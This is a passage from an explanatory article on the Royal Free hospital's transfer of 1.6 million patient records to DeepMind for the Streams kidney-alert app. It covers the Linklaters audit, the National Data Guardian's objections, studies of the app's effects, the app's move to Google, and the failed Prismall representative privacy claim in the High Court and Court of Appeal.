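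### How many records did the tests use?

Google and DeepMind later argued in court that the ICO had misunderstood the testing. They relied on Hughes's estimate that clinicians had looked at the data of only 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's barrister answered that Denham had investigated before reaching her conclusion, and that the court did not have the full details of her investigation. Williams did not resolve the dispute.

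Hughes may well be right about the number, but it weakens the ruling less than Google and DeepMind suggested. Under the 1998 Act, holding personal data counted as processing it, so DeepMind was processing everyone's records whether or not a doctor looked at them. A small number also makes the breach of Principle Three look worse, because it is hard to see why DeepMind needed 1.6 million people's records for tests that needed only 300.

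### The Linklaters audit

The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit. Its report, dated 17 May 2018, found that DeepMind used patient data only to provide Streams, under the trust's direction, and found nothing to cast doubt on its security. Linklaters' *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018) summarised the audit's conclusion as that the use of Streams was lawful, with some room for improvement.

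The auditors made three recommendations about DeepMind. In *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, King (2018) accepted them or said they were in hand. The contract should require DeepMind to warn the trust if the trust's instructions seemed to break data protection law. DeepMind should keep checking what staff with remote access to the systems were doing. The trust should also end the January 2016 memorandum of understanding, which set out plans for a much wider partnership. King said the memorandum was no longer relevant, but neither side had cancelled it.

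The ICO had asked for an audit "of the trial", but King described it as an audit of the trust's "current data processing arrangements". medConfidential pointed out that the auditors had excluded anything before their appointment from their review, and said the auditors had expressly declined to justify the collection of 1.6 million records. The report did give a practical reason for DeepMind to keep holding so much data. According to medConfidential, the auditors said the hospital's systems could not yet supply a patient's data live, though they expected this to be temporary.

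Linklaters nevertheless concluded that the testing had not breached the trust's duty of confidence. It argued that the legal test should be whether sharing the data would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. It also argued that the testing counted as direct care, since its sole purpose was eventually to use Streams to care for those patients. Finally, it argued that there could be no breach of confidence unless someone suffered harm.

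IAPP's *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app* reported that the ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, told the trust to deal with the compliance issues in the audit "swiftly and robustly". On 9 August, Denham asked Caldicott for her view of the confidentiality argument and admitted that she knew of no guidance written for hospitals in this position (*Common law duty of confidentiality*, 2018).

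Caldicott replied on 21 August that she fundamentally disagreed. The National Data Guardian made these objections:

- The test should be what the patient would reasonably expect, not what would trouble a clinician.
- Linklaters had relied heavily on a case from 2000 about anonymised data, which the courts had decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Later judgments had moved towards the patient's expectations.
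- Doctors could not rely on Streams while they were testing it, so any help it gave patients was "limited and secondary" to the purpose of the transfer.
- Interfering with someone's reasonable expectation of privacy was enough for a breach, without any further harm.

She acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the common law, but her argument is the stronger one. The duty of confidence exists so that patients can speak freely to their doctors, and it would not protect them much if doctors could decide by their own consciences when it applied. Linklaters' definition of direct care would also cover almost any work on a product that a hospital hoped to use one day.

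The ICO closed the case in July 2019. It said that the Royal Free had completed every action in the undertaking and that there were "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing" in Streams. This statement covered only current processing and did not withdraw the ICO's finding about the testing. On 23 August, Caldicott released her correspondence with Denham in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*. She called the use of the data "very well-intentioned" but repeated that implied consent had been the wrong basis for it.

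### Did Streams help patients?

Suleyman and King had said in 2017 that nurses were saving up to two hours a day. Two studies in July 2019 tested the app's effects more carefully. Suleyman co-wrote both with several DeepMind staff and the clinicians who had helped design the app, so they all had reason to hope for good results.

Both studies compared the Royal Free Hospital, which had Streams, with Barnet Hospital, which did not. They covered patients from May 2016 to January 2017, before the launch, and from May to September 2017, after it. The main question was whether more patients left hospital with their creatinine back to within 120% of its normal level. Much of the data came from the Streams database, including some from before the app went live.

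Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, studied emergency patients who already had AKI when they arrived. They compared 755 cases at the Royal Free Hospital before Streams launched with 439 afterwards. The odds of recovery did not change significantly immediately after the launch (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.87). The trend in the hospital's recovery rates did improve, but it was not significantly better than the trend at Barnet.

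The share of acute kidney injury cases that doctors missed did fall, from 12.4% to 3.3% in a review of patients' notes at the Royal Free Hospital. A specialist typically looked at an alert within 11.5 minutes. Patients with drug-related kidney problems also got treatment about an hour sooner.

The results for patients who developed AKI after admission were similar. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) found no effect on recovery (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.58 to 1.71). It also found that average costs fell by £2,123 per patient relative to Barnet, although this figure excluded the cost of the technology and the interval ran from £222 to £4,024.

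These studies could not show how much the app contributed, because the hospital introduced it together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. Barnet was also running its own improvement projects. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include either a worthwhile benefit or some harm. The evidence suggests that Streams and the new way of working helped doctors notice AKI sooner, but it does not show that more patients recovered.

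Hughes later told the High Court that Streams had produced an estimated 52,000 AKI alerts, but not every alert helped a patient. In the months after the launch, reviewers examined 2,254 alerts at the Royal Free Hospital and found 919 genuine episodes of AKI. If that ratio held, 52,000 alerts would mean about 21,000 episodes, many of which doctors would have spotted without Streams.

### The move to Google and the end of Streams

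On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and another of its co-founders, wrote about the move with Suleyman and King in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018). They called it "a major milestone" and said they wanted Streams to become an AI-powered assistant for doctors and nurses everywhere. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but did not mention the ICO's ruling.

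Critics thought the move broke a promise. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that Suleyman had promised in 2016 to keep the data separate from Google's accounts, products and services. Powles called the announcement "trust demolition", according to The Next Web (2018). DeepMind answered that the data would not be connected to Google accounts. This addressed only part of the promise, since Streams itself was about to become a Google product. DOTmed reported that DeepMind also closed its panel of independent reviewers because it did not think a body set up for a UK company suited Google's plans to take the app abroad.

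Hospitals could refuse to move their contracts to Google. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) names Yeovil District Hospital as the only one that refused, after it decided it did not need Streams. The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019.

About two months later, the trust stopped using Streams to detect AKI, the purpose for which it had originally sent DeepMind the records. The app had been sending kidney alerts for less than three years. The trust also had patient data from before 1 January 2018 deleted. It kept using Streams for other purposes, but had stopped entirely by 31 January 2023.

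## The damages claim against Google and DeepMind

Google and DeepMind were already defending a damages claim over the records when the Royal Free stopped using Streams altogether. Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, was suing them on behalf of about 1.6 million people, with backing from the litigation funder LCM Funding UK Limited. He sued neither the Royal Free, the only organisation the ICO had ruled against, nor Suleyman, who had signed the 2015 agreement for Google UK.

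The High Court struck out the case before trial on 19 May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. The courts rejected his attempt to sue on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but they did not rule that the transfer was lawful.

### Two attempts at a claim

Outside competition law, England has no procedure designed for class actions. People with similar claims can join a group case, but each of them has to sign up, and signing people up is uneconomic when a claim is worth only a few hundred pounds. Alternatively, one person can bring a representative action, a centuries-old procedure, on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" in the claim. The others don't have to sign up or even know about the case, but the result binds them.

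Prismall first used this procedure on 28 September 2021, to sue for breaches of data protection law. That November the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, in which Richard Lloyd had sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had tracked their browsing and sold the data. Mrs Justice Williams, the High Court judge in Prismall's case, explained that Lloyd had lost for two reasons:

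- The Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for financial loss, injury or distress, which each of them would have to prove. It did not compensate them just for losing control of their data.
- Lloyd had tried to avoid assessing each person's harm by claiming only for the minimum that everyone had suffered. But his class included people who had visited one relevant website once and received no targeted adverts. The Supreme Court thought this too trivial for compensation.

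Prismall dropped his claim on 31 January 2022 and sued again on 28 April, this time for misuse of private information. The change dealt with Lloyd's first problem but not its second. In a case against Mirror Group Newspapers, the Court of Appeal had held that people in such claims could recover damages for losing control of their private information, as well as for any distress.

### What Prismall had to prove

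The courts developed the tort of misuse of private information under the influence of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A court first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. It decides this objectively from all the circumstances, including the purpose of the intrusion, the lack of consent, the effect on the claimant and how much of the information was already public. If so, the court then asks whether another interest outweighs the claimant's privacy. In newspaper cases this is usually freedom of expression, but Google and DeepMind could have pointed to the medical purpose of Streams.

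A claim must also meet a threshold of seriousness. Health information is normally private, but a claim can still fail if the information is trivial or bland enough.

Prismall alleged that Google and DeepMind had misused the records by obtaining them under a contract that allowed uses beyond patient care and Streams, storing them before the app was ready, using them to develop and test it, and using them to build up the companies' general capabilities for future profit. He did not complain about the live app, and his barrister, Timothy Pitt-Payne, accepted that its use from February 2017 was direct care.

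Williams did not accept the allegation about general capabilities as a separate wrong, because Prismall had not identified any extra use of the data. She did agree that Google and DeepMind's commercial plans at the time of the transfer were relevant to whether patients could expect privacy.

Google and DeepMind had not yet filed a defence when they asked the court to throw the claim out in October 2022. They had to show that the claim had no realistic prospect of success.

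### Why the weakest claim decided the case

The transfer had affected patients very differently. The Linklaters audit found an average of more than 100 HL7 messages per patient. Someone with chronic kidney disease might have had a long, detailed history sent to DeepMind, while other people had been to A&E once. A court normally sets damages by looking at what happened to each claimant, but it could not do this for 1.6 million people who were not taking part and whose names Prismall's lawyers mostly did not know.

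At the hearing, Pitt-Payne therefore accepted that Prismall could claim only for harm that all the patients had in common. Anyone who wanted more would have to leave the class and sue separately. This gave all the patients the same claim, but Williams then had to ignore everything that made some of their cases stronger. Pitt-Payne also accepted that the patients would not have the "same interest" unless each had a viable claim.

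The case therefore depended on the patient with the weakest claim, whom the lawyers called the "lowest common denominator". If that patient's claim would fail, so would everyone else's, a rule the barrister Thomas Evans called "one out all out" (Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*).

Lord Leggatt, who gave the leading judgment in *Lloyd*, had described a way around the problem. A court could use a representative action to decide the questions everyone shared, such as whether the defendant had broken the law, and leave damages for later individual claims. But he said this would have been uneconomic in *Lloyd*. Prismall's side did not propose it either.

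Pitt-Payne mainly argued that the differences between patients did not affect their right to privacy. He said that people must be able to trust their doctors, so anything a hospital records about a patient, however trivial, is private unless the hospital uses it for direct care. If Williams had agreed, even the patient with the weakest claim could have passed the first stage of the test.

She disagreed. She thought it would be undesirable if a hospital could infringe someone's rights just by sending a harmless letter to the wrong address. She also could not see how public information could become private because a hospital had written it down. She gave the example of someone with a fractured ankle who tweets about the injury, and about heading to hospital, before reaching A&E.

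The example works for the fracture itself, but few patients will have tweeted everything in their hospital record. Williams reasoned that she still had to assume the patient with the weakest claim had done so, because Prismall had given up the right to rely on differences between patients.

### The imagined patient

Williams described this patient in 11 points. The patient went to a Royal Free hospital once, with a condition that carried no particular sensitivity or stigma. The receptionist took a name and part of an address, and recorded the reason for the visit in very general terms or not at all. The patient left without seeing a clinician, so the hospital created no further record. The visit was already public knowledge, perhaps because the patient had posted about it on social media.

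The trust sent this record to DeepMind without telling the patient. DeepMind stored it securely, but for up to 12 months that storage arguably went beyond direct care. The company had wider commercial plans at first but never used the record for them. Its software converted the record into a format that Streams could display, but nobody opened the record before the app went live. The patient was not upset, and the only harm was the loss of control over the record.

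Parts of this were realistic. Hughes gave evidence that people "often" registered at the emergency department and left before anyone saw them, and that a receptionist might write only "unwell". Far fewer people must have done this and also publicised everything in their record.

Williams concluded that the imagined patient had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy or of passing the threshold of seriousness. The claim for damages would also have failed. DeepMind would have needed the record before the launch anyway, so she would have compensated the patient only for the months when DeepMind stored it too early. She thought that merited no more than a nominal sum. Pitt-Payne had not suggested even a rough figure.

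After reading the judgment, Prismall asked for a chance to redefine the class, but the judge refused. Excluding patients who had died before the transfer would have been easy, but it would have been much harder to exclude people who had made too much of their information public or whose records contained too little medical detail, since both were matters of degree. She also thought that Prismall's lawyers had chosen to argue the broad version of the claim and should not get a second attempt.

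### What Williams said about direct care

Williams also had to consider direct care to decide how strong the weakest claim was. She found that direct care covered "some, but by no means all" of the alleged misuse.

The judge would have treated the transfer as direct care if the trust had sent the records when Streams needed them to go live. But the trust sent them about 16 months earlier, when Google and DeepMind may still have had broader purposes. She thought Prismall had a realistic prospect of showing that the transfer and part of the storage were not direct care. His claim therefore failed for other reasons, though she did not rule that the transfer was unlawful.

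Her view of a later transfer helps DeepMind, because it suggests that a hospital can load everyone's records, including those of people who may never come back, into an app shortly before launch. But she reached it after Pitt-Payne had conceded that the live app was direct care. She therefore never had to decide whether implied consent could cover everyone in the live app, the question that had troubled ICO staff.

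Williams disagreed with Caldicott about testing. She proceeded on Hughes's account that clinicians had opened only 200 to 300 patients' records, because she found nothing specific in the ICO's letter to contradict it. She held that this testing was "clearly an aspect of direct care". In her view, Caldicott had relied on a blanket rule that a system still in testing cannot provide care, without considering the limited tests Hughes described.

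This supports what the trust and Linklaters had argued, but only for those few hundred patients, and it rests on evidence that nobody had tested at trial. Williams did not discuss the trust's conflicting description of the tests from July 2016.

### The appeal

Williams refused permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2024 and agreed with her. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) accepted in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* that patients normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in medical notes that identify them. But they held that this was only a starting point, because a court must still consider how serious the misuse was and whether the patient had made the information public. They stressed that patients who publicise part of their treatment do not necessarily lose privacy in the rest of their notes.

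Google's barrister, Antony White, had relied on two newspaper interviews to show that some patients publicise their treatment. In one, a new mother described how doctors had used Streams in treating her. In the other, Prismall talked about his liver transplant to encourage football fans to join the organ donor register. The judges said that using the patients' altruism against them was "not an attractive" argument, but they accepted the legal point behind it.

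In the same passage, the judges wrote that Google had used patients' medical records on a large scale "for its own commercial purposes". This went further than Williams, who had found nothing to contradict the evidence that Google and DeepMind used the records only for Streams. The judges also wrote that DeepMind had accepted in 2017 that it "had got it wrong". They were referring to Suleyman and King's post, but it contained no admission of breaking the law.

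By now Pitt-Payne had drafted a narrower class. It still included people with radiology records or GP blood tests, but included other hospital patients only if their records showed treatment. This would have removed people who left without seeing anyone, but not people who had posted about their visit. The judges imagined someone who went to Chase Farm with a suspected broken leg, learned that it was only bruised, got a painkiller and put all of this on social media. That patient's claim would still fail, and the class claim would fail with it. More generally, Sharp and colleagues said that a representative claim for misuse of private information "is always going to be very difficult to bring", because each person's circumstances affect whether they can expect privacy.

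A smaller claim might have survived. Both sides seemed to accept that Williams's reasons did not apply to people who were in the class because of radiology records or blood tests. The judges asked Pitt-Payne whether he wanted to continue for Prismall and those groups alone, but he did not ask to. White suggested that a class that small would not be worth the cost. The judges said they could not tell whether he was right.

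They left the other disputes open, including the limits of direct care and how many patients' data DeepMind had used in the tests. They recorded that both sides accepted that individual patients might sue and win, subject to time limits. Prismall's own lawyers had warned Williams that those limits might make it difficult to bring a new claim.

### Reactions to the ruling

Many lawyers saw the ruling as a natural consequence of *Lloyd*. Evans thought it confirmed the correct approach. He said claimants face a dilemma, because if they plead a broad case they expose the differences between them, but if they plead only what they share, too little may be left to win. Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal supports strike out of representative action* (2025) told businesses that they now had more clarity and faced less risk of mass privacy claims. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative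 information law claims* (2025) predicted that such claims would stop altogether.

Representative actions can still work when everyone's loss is calculated in the same way. Clarke Willmott's *Court of Appeal allows secret commissions claim to proceed* reported that the court had allowed one earlier in 2024 against Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, over secret commissions. But Charles Russell Speechlys' *Representative actions* cited two 2025 cases, against the drug company Indivior and the AI company Stability AI, as evidence that claimants were still struggling with the procedure.

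The Royal Free patients are free to sue individually, but the law firm Mills & Reeve thought that pursuing a claim alone would be vastly disproportionate to the damages one person could hope to win. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal*, published on the blog of Pitt-Payne's own chambers, noted that even if 99.9% of people would keep a piece of information private, the few who post it online can defeat the claim for everyone.

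Dove and Taylor (2025) published a case note on the appeal in the *Medical Law Review*. The same journal carried *Private by default*, Mourby's (2025) longer critique of the High Court's reasoning. Mourby objected that the court's imagined patient was nothing like a normal one, since most people who go to hospital see a clinician and do not post a full account online. The ICO had asked what an ordinary patient would expect and reached the opposite conclusion from the court about the same transfer.

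Mourby proposed that courts presume a reasonable expectation of privacy whenever someone uses identifiable patient data for anything other than care. The defendant would then need evidence to rebut the presumption. She acknowledged that the Supreme Court had declined to create such a presumption in a 2022 case about criminal investigations, but argued that medical confidentiality deserved different treatment.

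Mourby's proposal would make it easier for an individual patient to sue, but it might not have saved Prismall's claim. A defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the patient had made the information public, and the imagined patient had done so.

Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* suggested two changes that deal more directly with the class problem, though Hausfeld is a firm that acts for claimants and stands to gain from them. One was to claim the fee patients could reasonably have charged for the use of their data, which might avoid some of the differences between patients. The other was to extend the system for competition cases to data claims. That system allows a tribunal to award damages to a class as a whole and reduce the total to allow for members who lost nothing, so a few patients who had posted about their visits could have reduced the award without defeating everyone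 else's claim.
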